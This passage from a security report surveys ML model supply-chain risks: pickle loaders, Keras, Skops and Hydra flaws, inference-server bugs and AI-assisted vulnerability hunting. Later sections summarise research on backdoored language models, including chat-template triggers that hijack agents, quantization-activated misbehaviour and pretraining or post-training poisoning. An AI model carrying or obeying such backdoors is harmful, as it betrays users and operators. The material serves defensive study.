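One list of allowed classes and functions is unlikely to suit every library, so Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to produce a separate list for each. They reasoned that a flair model, for example, should need only the classes and functions that flair uses to rebuild its models. The script that trained a particular model is usually private, but the library's source code is public and defines what each type of model can contain.

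PickleBall starts with the model class the user expects to load. If the class has its own rebuilding function, PickleBall adds that function to its policy and examines the types of the function's arguments. Otherwise, it adds the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for every new type until none are left. The finished policy lists everything the file may import and the much smaller subset it may call. For the flair library, PickleBall allowed 1,186 imports but only 62 calls.

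A modified interpreter then enforces the policy. When a file references something that isn't on the import list, the interpreter supplies an inert stand-in, which raises an error only if the stand-in is used. A stricter loader would reject outright the many model files that contain leftover training records, even though those records play no part in running the model.

The researchers tested PickleBall, PyTorch's weights-only loading and two scanners on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. The scanners look for suspicious behaviour and raise an alert.

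| Tool | Type | Harmless models accepted (of 252) | Malicious models stopped (of 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 236 | 75 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 252 | 44 |
| Weights-only loading | Restricted loader | 157 | 84 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 201 | 84 |

Both restricted loaders stopped every malicious model, but PickleBall accepted 44 more harmless models than the other. It took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, which it has to do only when the library changes, and added less than 2% to the typical loading time. Of the 51 harmless models it rejected, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image recognition models, mostly because their files use inconsistent names for the same components. Users of other libraries would therefore see a failure rate far below the overall 20%.

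The perfect score against malicious models is less informative, because none of the 84 models came from an attacker trying to defeat PickleBall. Researchers had already found 82 of them on Hugging Face using scanners, and Kellas and colleagues wrote the other two to get past scanners. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could combine permitted functions in a harmful way. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work. PickleBall assumes that the library itself is trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against someone who has taken over the library.

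Scanners have improved since then. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, tested PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and found that it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Users who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them. The researchers' scanner, DITTO, follows the steps the pickle interpreter would take and judges each function by how the file uses it, not just by its name. On a benchmark they assembled themselves, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

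### How common pickle still is

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 44.9% of them contained a pickle file. Pickle was the only format for 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. More than 500 pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, so the remaining use is not limited to inexperienced hobbyists.

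Pickle looked even more common when measured by repository downloads. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise from 500 million to 2.1 billion monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files over the two years to March 2025. However, repositories that also offered safetensors accounted for 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion, and many of their users will have loaded the safetensors copy. Pickle-only repositories had a little over 400 million downloads, so people probably loaded pickle files somewhere between 400 million and 2.1 billion times a month. Part of the rise reflects the growth of the hub, since the number of repositories that passed the 1,000-download threshold grew about sevenfold during the study.

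Newer models are much less likely to use pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. Only 929 (9.3%) contained a pickle file. The most popular of these, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The 44.9% and 9.3% figures for pickle's share, taken a year apart, are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of models. The earlier count included popular models of any age, while the later one included only those created from July 2025 onward. The two groups also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, which can be misleading, whereas Qin and colleagues used Hugging Face's scan results and checked the files that had none. However, Qin and colleagues excluded only 580 of 10,125 suspected files, so misidentified files probably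 explain little of the gap. The most likely explanation is that most developers who publish a popular model today avoid pickle, while people still download older models that contain pickle files.

Developers who avoid pickle can use safetensors or GGUF, a rival format that also stores data without instructions. Safetensors seems to be the usual choice for large language models. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that many leading open models now come in safetensors by default.

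Estimates for the whole hub are far lower. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) estimates that only 6.6% of models use safetensors. Hugging Face calls safetensors the default on its hub, but says, perhaps loosely, that "tens of thousands of models" use it, in a month when the hub held 2.7 million. Most repositories on the hub matter little to an attacker, however, because hardly anyone uses them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, collected 2.67 million repositories in February 2026. After they removed those less than six months old and those too small to be likely to contain a model, 967,002 remained, and only 66,909 of those had two or more likes. Among those 66,909, safetensors was slightly more common in the most downloaded models.

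A count weighted by downloads would measure exposure better than any of these. The most recent such count appears to be from March 2025, and it can't distinguish between file types within a repository. Hugging Face could settle the question by publishing how often people download each type of file.

### What the move to the PyTorch Foundation could change

Transferring safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, reduced the project's dependence on Hugging Face but did not make existing files safer. The company can no longer change the project's rules alone, and it says anyone can now become a maintainer through a documented process. This helps if the company loses interest, but each additional maintainer adds an account that an attacker could try to steal.

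The bigger change may come from PyTorch itself. Its standard saving function still writes pickle by default, according to the May 2026 documentation, *Serialization semantics* (2026). A developer who follows the basic instructions therefore produces a pickle file, even though PyTorch will then load it cautiously. Hugging Face is working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch's core may use safetensors to save models. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), two Hugging Face employees describe the goal as a safe format "everywhere by default". If PyTorch makes that switch, developers who use the default would save new models as safetensors instead of pickle without having to make a decision about security.

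The maintainers also plan to support more compressed number types, including some smaller than a byte, and to let each processor load only its own part of a large model. Both changes would help people run large models, but every loader would have more cases to check. In 2023, when the library supported a simpler set of types, the auditors found that it could miscalculate the size of an array if a file specified extreme dimensions.

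## What attacks remain when the file format is safe?

Safetensors prevents the attack that pickle allows, but other software still has to build the model around the weights in the file, usually by following a description that the publisher supplies. An attacker can put something harmful in that description, exploit mistakes in the code that reads the file, or train the model to misbehave.

### How a loader turns data into a function call

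Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, saves a model as a ZIP archive that includes a description of the model's layers in JSON, the same text format that safetensors uses for its header. The description lists each layer's Python class, the module that contains the class, and settings such as the layer's size. Keras loads the model by importing each class and calling it with those settings.

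JSON has no instruction for calling a function, but Keras calls the functions named in a model's JSON description. If Keras doesn't check those names, an attacker who writes the description can name a function that runs operating system commands and supply a command as one of the settings. This gives the attacker the same power as pickle's import and call instructions.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger depends on how much a file can describe. An ONNX file can only combine operations from a limited list, which limits what an attacker can do, but many models don't fit the format. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, can use a simple description because all its models have the same basic structure. Keras supports many kinds of layer, including ones developers define, so its loader has far more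 names to check.

### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues examined the source code of two libraries that offer to load complete models securely. Keras has a safe mode, on by default, that should stop a file from running Python code hidden in a Lambda layer (a layer containing a developer's own function). Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for scikit-learn models, lists any types that aren't already trusted, for the user to approve before loading.

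The researchers found six new flaws, each of which allowed arbitrary code execution.

| Library | Flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | The loader accepted ordinary Python functions as layers | Version 3.9 imports only from a list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own |
| Keras | A file could call Keras's internal functions, including one that turned safe mode off | The loader accepts only objects that Keras is designed to save, and blocks several internal functions |
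| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format, and users got no warning | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to those files |
| Skops | The loader checked two fields, but a third determined what the file could reach | Version 0.12.0 also shows the third field to the user |
| Skops | The loader checked a function's full name but used only part of it | Version 0.12.0 rejects names that don't match the function it will run |
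| Skops | A tool for writing model documentation could switch to a pickle-based loader without warning | Version 0.13.0 does this only with the user's permission |

The first two Keras flaws show why this kind of problem is hard to fix. Keras's developers responded to the first by limiting imports to trusted modules, but the researchers then found functions inside those modules that they could combine into a new attack. Kellas and colleagues leave open the possibility of a similar attack on PickleBall. A list of trusted code is safe only if nothing on it can do harm, whatever arguments an attacker supplies, and developers must recheck this each time they add to the list.

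Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, declined to fix the third flaw and said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code," it told the researchers. The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway, but many users are slow to install such fixes.

### What the hub's scanners missed

A model hub could catch malicious files before anyone loads them. To test this, Digregorio and colleagues got permission from Hugging Face to upload a working exploit for each of the six flaws, along with five ordinary and malicious Keras models for comparison. They uploaded the files undisguised, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face runs four scanners on each upload and displays the most serious verdict.

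The hub labelled three of the exploits "Unsafe". One Keras exploit never got a final label because a scanner didn't finish. The hub labelled the other two, both in the Skops format, "Safe", although none of the scanners supported Skops, a format Hugging Face promotes. One scanner returned "No issue" and another "not a model", and the hub turned these results into the "Safe" label.

The scanners also raised false alarms. The hub labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer, although the layer did nothing. Only one scanner caught the exploit for the first Keras flaw, and its vendor had added a rule for it after the flaw became public.

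Eleven files are too few to estimate how often the scanners fail, and the scanners do find many problems. By April 2025, the one from the security company Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. But Hugging Face could avoid the mistake with Skops without making difficult judgements about borderline files, by showing "not scanned" whenever its scanners don't support a format.

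### How much people trust a setting called "safe mode"

Labels and settings can also change how carefully people treat a file. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models, without telling them that the study was about security. The 53 saw short scripts that loaded a shared model. They rated how comfortable they would be running each one and could explain any discomfort.

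| Setting | Average comfort (of 10) | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (53%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (25%) |

Four of the eight people who still worried with safe mode on were security specialists. Thirty-nine of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files.

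The researchers recruited people through social media and direct contact, and call the results indicative rather than representative. They also measured how people felt about a script, which may not match how they act at work. Some of the drop in concern was reasonable, because safe mode does block the best-known attack on Keras files. Nobody saw the same protection under a different name, so the survey can't show how much of the drop came from the word "safe".

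### One configuration library, three vulnerable frameworks

Loaders can also inherit this problem from a library they share. In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a case involving Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. Developers use Hydra to build complicated objects from a text description. One of its functions takes a name and arguments, and calls whatever has that name.

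Three research libraries passed text from model files to this function: NeMo from NVIDIA, Uni2TS from Salesforce, and FlexTok from Apple and a Swiss university. Their developers apparently expected the text to name only their own classes. But Hydra accepts the name of any function, so a malicious model could run whatever code its author wanted.

Uni2TS and FlexTok use only safetensors files for their weights. With Uni2TS, an attacker would change the settings file stored next to the weights. With FlexTok, the attacker could also use the free-text section of the safetensors file's header. A safetensors loader would correctly treat that section as text, but FlexTok would then pass it to Hydra.

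Models that use the three libraries had tens of millions of downloads. More than 700 models on Hugging Face were in NeMo's format in January 2026, and the flaw in NeMo seems to have existed since at least 2020. Unit 42 alerted the developers in April 2025, and all three libraries now have fixes. By December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that exploited the flaws. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a product that detects such models, so it benefits from publicising the problem, but NVIDIA and Salesforce also rated the flaws in their own libraries as high severity.

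A single patch to Hydra couldn't easily have protected everyone, because the function is designed to call whatever the description names. Hydra's developers added a warning to the documentation and wrote a list of forbidden functions, which had not yet appeared in a released version in January 2026. Such a list is weak protection because Python programs can often reach the same function under several names. Each of the three libraries therefore needed its own list of what to allow. NeMo's developers also made their loader check the imported object as well as the name in the file.

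In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than 100 Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Many of those may be safe. A library that uses Hydra only to read its own developers' settings, for example, never passes it text from outsiders. But someone has to check each library to find out.

### Models that come with their own code

Some publishers include Python code instead of a description, for example because a new type of model needs calculations that Transformers doesn't yet support. Users agree to run it by turning on the `trust_remote_code` option. The code can then do anything on the machine that the user can do.

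*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.7%. New repositories with custom code rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. The share is small, but it includes prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1, and a count of repositories doesn't measure how many people use them.

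The study also ran four security scanners, including PickleScan, on these repositories. None raised an alert about the code that runs during loading, but this is weak evidence of safety because the scanners mainly inspect saved model files. A general-purpose code checker flagged 4.6% of the repositories, most often for loading saved objects unsafely, for example with pickle. A publisher can therefore store the weights as safetensors and still expose users to the risks of pickle through the accompanying code.

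Asking users for consent also works only if every program involved passes the request on to them. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, reports that several of NeMo's tools for importing Hugging Face models always turned `trust_remote_code` on. Users who imported a model this way ran any code in its folder without seeing a warning. Cherny, of the security company Cato Networks, reported the flaw to NVIDIA in September 2025, and it became public in February 2026.

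### Mistakes in the code that reads the file

Even a loader that never calls a function named in a file can contain ordinary programming mistakes. Model files give the length of each array and piece of text, and the loader sets aside memory to match. If it doesn't check these lengths, a false one can make it read or write outside that memory. Often the program crashes, but an attacker who can control what is written may be able to take over the program.

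*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) reports six CVE entries for memory corruption in model file parsers and warns that supposedly safe formats are also affected. In one case, a parser failed to allocate memory for a name because the GGUF file was damaged.

More recent tests of a GGUF parser are encouraging. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), the parser rejected every malformed file the researchers had designed. A fuzzer, which keeps altering files and watches for crashes, also ran the parser more than 12 million times in 24 hours without finding a crash or memory corruption. The study notes that flaws could remain in parts of the parser that these tests didn't reach.

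PyTorch's weights-only loading has had more trouble. In April 2025, GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) disclosed a critical flaw that let a file run code despite the restriction. The memory flaw that PyTorch's developers fixed in January 2026 arose because the loader applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object and failed to check that an array's stated size matched the data in the file, according to GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026). GitHub rated the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists version 2.10.0 as the fix and notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation at the end of January 2026.

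Cherny reported a mismatch between stated and actual array sizes in December 2025, but the report was closed as out of scope two days after GitHub published its advisory. Cherny's April 2026 article presents the problem as unsolved, but its description is so similar to the advisory's that version 2.10.0 may already have fixed it. PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) records a different flaw in that version, in the loader for another PyTorch format, pt2. An attacker needs access to the machine to use this flaw, but a working exploit is public.

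Mistakes like these are easier to fix than the Keras and Hydra flaws. No legitimate model needs a false array size, so PyTorch's developers can reject one without breaking anyone's work. But when Keras's developers restrict which functions a file can name, they may also block models that people use.

### Chat templates

A language model takes a single sequence of text as input, so a chat template has to combine the messages in a conversation and mark who wrote each one. In a GGUF file, the template is a small program in the templating language Jinja2, stored with the weights, and the serving software runs it every time someone sends a message.

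In 2024, a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, ran templates without restrictions, so a malicious template could execute arbitrary commands on the user's machine. The developers fixed this by running templates in a sandbox, which blocks access to the rest of the system.

A sandbox can't stop a chat template from changing the conversation, because that is what templates are for. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that an attacker can add a few lines to the template of a legitimate GGUF model and publish the result without changing the weights. When a user's message contains a chosen phrase, the altered template adds hidden instructions that the model treats as coming from its operator.

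The researchers tested the altered template on 18 models from seven families. Without the trigger phrase, performance didn't measurably change. With it, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, and the models included a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. The researchers also tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. On one benchmark, the template hijacked the agent in 61% of cases with a Mistral model, 69% with an OpenAI model and 19% with a Qwen model. A defence that marks outside text as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the instructions came from the template.

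Hugging Face's scanners raised no alert about the altered files. When the paper was published, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes an app for running models locally, had committed to a fix. The risk comes mostly from converted copies, since the original developers usually publish full-size weights and volunteers make the GGUF versions that many people download.

A company can protect itself by comparing a file's template with the original developer's. Fogel and colleagues point out that this would also flag many harmless changes, because organisations often customise templates. But in April 2026 the roughly 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates. If Hugging Face reviewed each template, a single review would cover almost 600 files on average, and an attacker's altered template would show up as a new template. Reviewers could still miss a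 well-disguised instruction.

### Weights trained to misbehave

No file format can ensure that a model's weights make it behave safely, so a valid safetensors file can contain a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the input.

Even testing the model may not help if users run a different version of it. People often compress models through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and so changes it slightly. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave normally at full precision but misbehave after conversion to GGUF. Across three models and nine types of GGUF compression, the attack increased insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, the insertion of chosen content by 85.0 points and refusals of harmless requests by 30.1 points. The attack works because everyone uses the same public rounding method, so an attacker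 can work out in advance how the weights will change.

An attacker may not need access to the model, because developers train language models on text from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much malicious text it takes to create a backdoor. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

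With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. In these experiments, the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison.

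However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data, and that leading models are much larger than the ones tested. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

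Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which the backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

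One trigger was an unusual string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily appear on Anthropic's computers. The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, tried each prompt 32 times, and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

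| Model size | Folder path trigger | Unusual string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The attack scored 92.7% when allowed 32 attempts, but its average success rate per attempt could be as low as 8%. Even so, an agent with many users might encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger, so routine testing would probably miss the backdoor.

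The attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 250 documents in the earlier study contained. When the researchers cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes issued the command. Success rose with model size, but the researchers tested only three fairly small models, so they can't tell whether the trend continues up to the largest models.

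Attackers could also target the later stages of training, where developers use much smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests made it comply with them more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present. An attacker would first need access to that dataset, perhaps through a contractor who helps write it. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the public web.

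Training data can be a shared component too. Hu and colleagues trained their models on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages that any developer can download. If an attacker's documents got into a collection like this, they would reach every developer who trained on it. The maintainers could delete the documents once someone noticed them, but that wouldn't change models already trained on them.

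## What happens when many AI systems run the same code?

Attackers can break into a company even if it loads only trustworthy models, because the frameworks and serving software that run those models contain ordinary bugs. Whether one fix reaches every company with the same bug depends largely on how the flawed code got into their systems.

### A flaw that developers copied

In November 2025, the security company Oligo described the same mistake in six programs for running language models. A large model often runs as several processes on several machines, and the processes have to exchange data. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that the six programs exchanged this data through a messaging library called ZeroMQ and used pickle to turn each incoming message into a Python object. ZeroMQ's Python version has a convenience function that receives a message and unpickles it in one call.

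This is safe as long as only the program's own processes can send messages. But the six programs accepted messages over the network without checking who sent them, so anyone who could reach the connection could send a malicious pickle and run code on the server. Storing the model's weights as safetensors doesn't prevent this, because the malicious pickle is in the message, not the model file.

| Program | Where the code came from | Response |
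|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Not documented | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | Not documented | May 2025: made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Not documented | May 2025: added a check that the sender knows a secret key |
| Max Server (Modular) | vLLM and SGLang | June 2025: replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format |
| SGLang | vLLM | Incomplete fixes as of November 2025 |
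| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | Not documented | No fix as of November 2025 |

The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both projects. Lumelsky blames code reuse for the whole pattern but gives no such evidence for Meta, NVIDIA or Microsoft. Their developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently, much as Knight and Leveson's students made the same geometric mistakes without talking to each other. Lumelsky also notes that documentation rarely warns about the function, and that AI coding tools tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. Either could lead separate teams to the same flaw.

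The fixes spread much more slowly than the code had. Meta fixed Llama Stack seven months before NVIDIA and the vLLM developers fixed their programs, and vLLM users who read about Meta's flaw had no reason to think it applied to them. Each of the four teams that fixed the problem had to design its own solution.

If the six programs had all used one package for passing messages between model processes, its developers could have replaced pickle for all of them at once. Until then, the package would have exposed them all. The programs did all use the ZeroMQ library, but its developers were in the same position as Hydra's. The function works as designed, and removing it would break programs that use it safely on closed networks.

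Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to AI servers in commercial use. Many other kinds of program also use ZeroMQ, so this figure doesn't measure how many AI servers are vulnerable. Oligo sells a product that detects this attack, and its report describes demonstrations on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but no real attacks.

### A video decoder inside vLLM

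A serious vLLM flaw made public in 2026 came from a dependency. Some models that vLLM serves can process video. When a user sends a link, the server downloads the video and passes it to OpenCV, a popular library for images and video. OpenCV comes with its own copy of FFmpeg, a collection of video decoders, and one of the decoders could write past the end of the memory set aside for it. An attacker could therefore take over the server by sending it a link to a specially made video.

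Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) lists 18 affected vLLM releases, from 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, and identifies 0.14.1 as the fixed version. It also notes that a standard installation doesn't require users to have a key, and that the attack works even if the operator requires one.

The attack also relied on a mistake in vLLM, whose error messages could reveal where the program kept its data in memory. This greatly weakens the random memory arrangement that Birman and Schneider recommended for identical systems, because that defence works only while the arrangement stays secret.

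In principle, correcting the decoder once protects every program that uses it. But the correction has to pass from FFmpeg to OpenCV, and then to vLLM, before an operator can install it. Updating FFmpeg on the server doesn't change the copy inside OpenCV. The correction has one more step to reach Red Hat's customers, since three of the company's AI products could also be affected. Red Hat had no workaround it considered good enough to recommend. Even so, operators were better off than with ShadowMQ, because they could tell from vLLM's version number whether they had the flaw.

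OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* says vLLM has more than three million downloads a month. The number of vulnerable servers must be far smaller than the headline suggests, because one server can account for many downloads and the flaw affects only servers running video models. Orca Security knew of no attacks when the flaw became public, but warned that the published details were enough to reproduce it.

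### Ray, where there was no patch to install

Attackers have for years exploited Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs over a cluster, a group of machines working together. Users can submit jobs through Ray's interface without logging in, so anyone who can reach the interface over the internet can run code on the cluster.

Ray's developers dispute that this problem, listed as CVE-2023-48022, is a vulnerability. They designed Ray for closed networks and tell users to provide the security themselves. Lumelsky and Elbaz point out in *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) that many users don't follow this advice and that no version of Ray fixes the problem directly.

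Oligo first saw attackers exploiting it in late 2023. MITRE (2024) records that they stole computing power and exposed sensitive data. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz described a new campaign by different attackers, who may have been active since September 2024. These attackers submitted a job to an exposed cluster and then used Ray's scheduler to run their code on every machine in it. They mostly mined cryptocurrency, using only about 60% of the processors so that the owners would be less likely to notice. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account they used to distribute their software, but five days later they were using GitHub. GitHub removed that copy on 17 November, and they put up another the same day.

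Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign, but a caption in the same article calls the increase tenfold, so its size is doubtful. Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only an unspecified portion of the rest as vulnerable or already compromised. The real number of victims could therefore be much lower than 230,000. Even so, nearly two years after the first warnings, attackers still found exposed clusters valuable enough to write scripts that shut down each other's mining software.

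Participants in the 2008 workshop on Air Force computers expected identical systems to be safer against this kind of attack, because experts could prepare one good configuration for all of them. Ray's users all got the same configuration, but each still had to make the most important decision themselves. A default that required a password would have protected people who never read the security guidelines, much as PyTorch's weights-only default does.

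### Six projects under one foundation

The PyTorch Foundation now hosts PyTorch, Ray, vLLM and safetensors. It began taking on projects besides PyTorch in April 2025 and hosts six in total, according to its *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*. The other two are DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on many processors, and Helion, a tool for writing code that runs on graphics processors. A developer could train a model, save it and serve it to users with software from this one foundation.

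Moving a project to a foundation doesn't put its code on any more machines. Companies were already using PyTorch with vLLM and Ray when each had a separate owner, and a flaw in one of them reached the same users then as it does now. However, the foundation promotes the projects as a set. When Ray joined in October 2025, PyTorch Foundation (2025) described the result as a "unified open source AI compute stack". If this persuades more companies to choose the same combination, a flaw in any of the six projects will affect more companies.

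The foundation could reduce risk by reviewing the projects together. For example, a security team that found unsafe messages in vLLM could check the other five projects for the same problem within days, and the foundation could forbid its projects from using pickle on network connections. These measures would not cover SGLang and Max Server, which are not among the six but are the two programs whose developers are known to have copied the ShadowMQ flaw.

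Sharing staff or equipment could also create a new point of failure. If all six projects used the same system to build and publish their releases, or the same few people had administrator access to all of them, one stolen password could affect every project. It isn't clear whether the foundation has combined any of these systems or roles, though Safetensors kept its own maintainers when it moved.

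### How quickly people install a fix

One fix protects everyone only if everyone installs it. Digregorio and colleagues, who found the six flaws in Keras and Skops, also examined how often people downloaded each version of Keras from 5 March 2025, when version 3.9.0 was released with critical security fixes, to 26 March, the day before the next release. Version 3.9.0 was the latest version throughout this period, so its downloads should have been at their peak.

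| Keras version | Downloads | Protection when loading models |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9.0 | 3.7 million | Safe mode, with imports limited to trusted modules |
| 2.13.1, 2.14.0 and 2.15.0 | 2.5 million | Safe mode only |
| 2.10.0, 2.11.0 and 2.12.0 | 2.2 million | No safe mode |

The new version accounted for 44% of these downloads but a smaller share of all downloads, because Digregorio and colleagues show only versions with more than 500,000 downloads. About a quarter of the downloads in the table were of versions that lack safe mode and have a known flaw that lets a model file run code. Keras's developers had fixed that flaw in 2023.

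Digregorio and colleagues call these figures a hint, not proof. Automated systems may download the same version many times a day, which would inflate that version's count. The figures also omit anyone who installed Keras in 2023 and hasn't downloaded it since. No comparable figures seem to exist for vLLM or PyTorch, so the Keras figures are the best available evidence on AI frameworks.

Many people who download old versions probably have a reason to, such as reproducing an earlier research result or loading models that a newer version can't. Digregorio and colleagues argue that AI developers often put this kind of compatibility ahead of security.

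If the 100 firms in the earlier example updated at the same rate, 56 of them would still have the flaw after three weeks. They might be in more danger than before, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find out what the developers fixed.

Users sometimes don't know that a fix exists. In January 2025, Keras's developers corrected an unsafe way of loading weights with pickle but published no advisory and requested no CVE number. Someone had apparently reported the problem almost a year earlier on a website that pays for such reports, which seems to have rejected it. A company that updates only when it sees a security notice would have missed this fix. Other vulnerabilities have no fix. Digregorio and colleagues cite a survey of vulnerabilities across the language model supply chain in which only 56% had one.

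### Who gains when AI finds flaws cheaply?

AI has made flaws much easier to find, which should favour shared components, because one search of a popular library helps all its users. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity.

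Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of the most serious reported flaws. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have since fixed it.

Most of the other flaws were still there, however. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the same day, when it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details that outsiders needed to check its claims. In its update, Anthropic responded to this kind of concern by saying that developers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes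 public, and that most of that time had not yet passed. But it also acknowledged that many maintainers had more reports than they could handle, and that some had asked it to slow down.

The extra time helped less than Anthropic had hoped. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the company's records almost five months into the project. By then Anthropic had 26,153 findings and had listed 2,736 of them in its public ledger. The ledger showed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Even if all 421 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, well over half of the 1,596 flaws reported by that date had no known patch. Some developers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the true number of fixes could be higher.

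Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the figures come from Anthropic's records. They also suggest that the model overstates how serious its findings are. Among findings that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports, all of which needed investigating. Three were wrong, one described a harmless bug and one described a real vulnerability.

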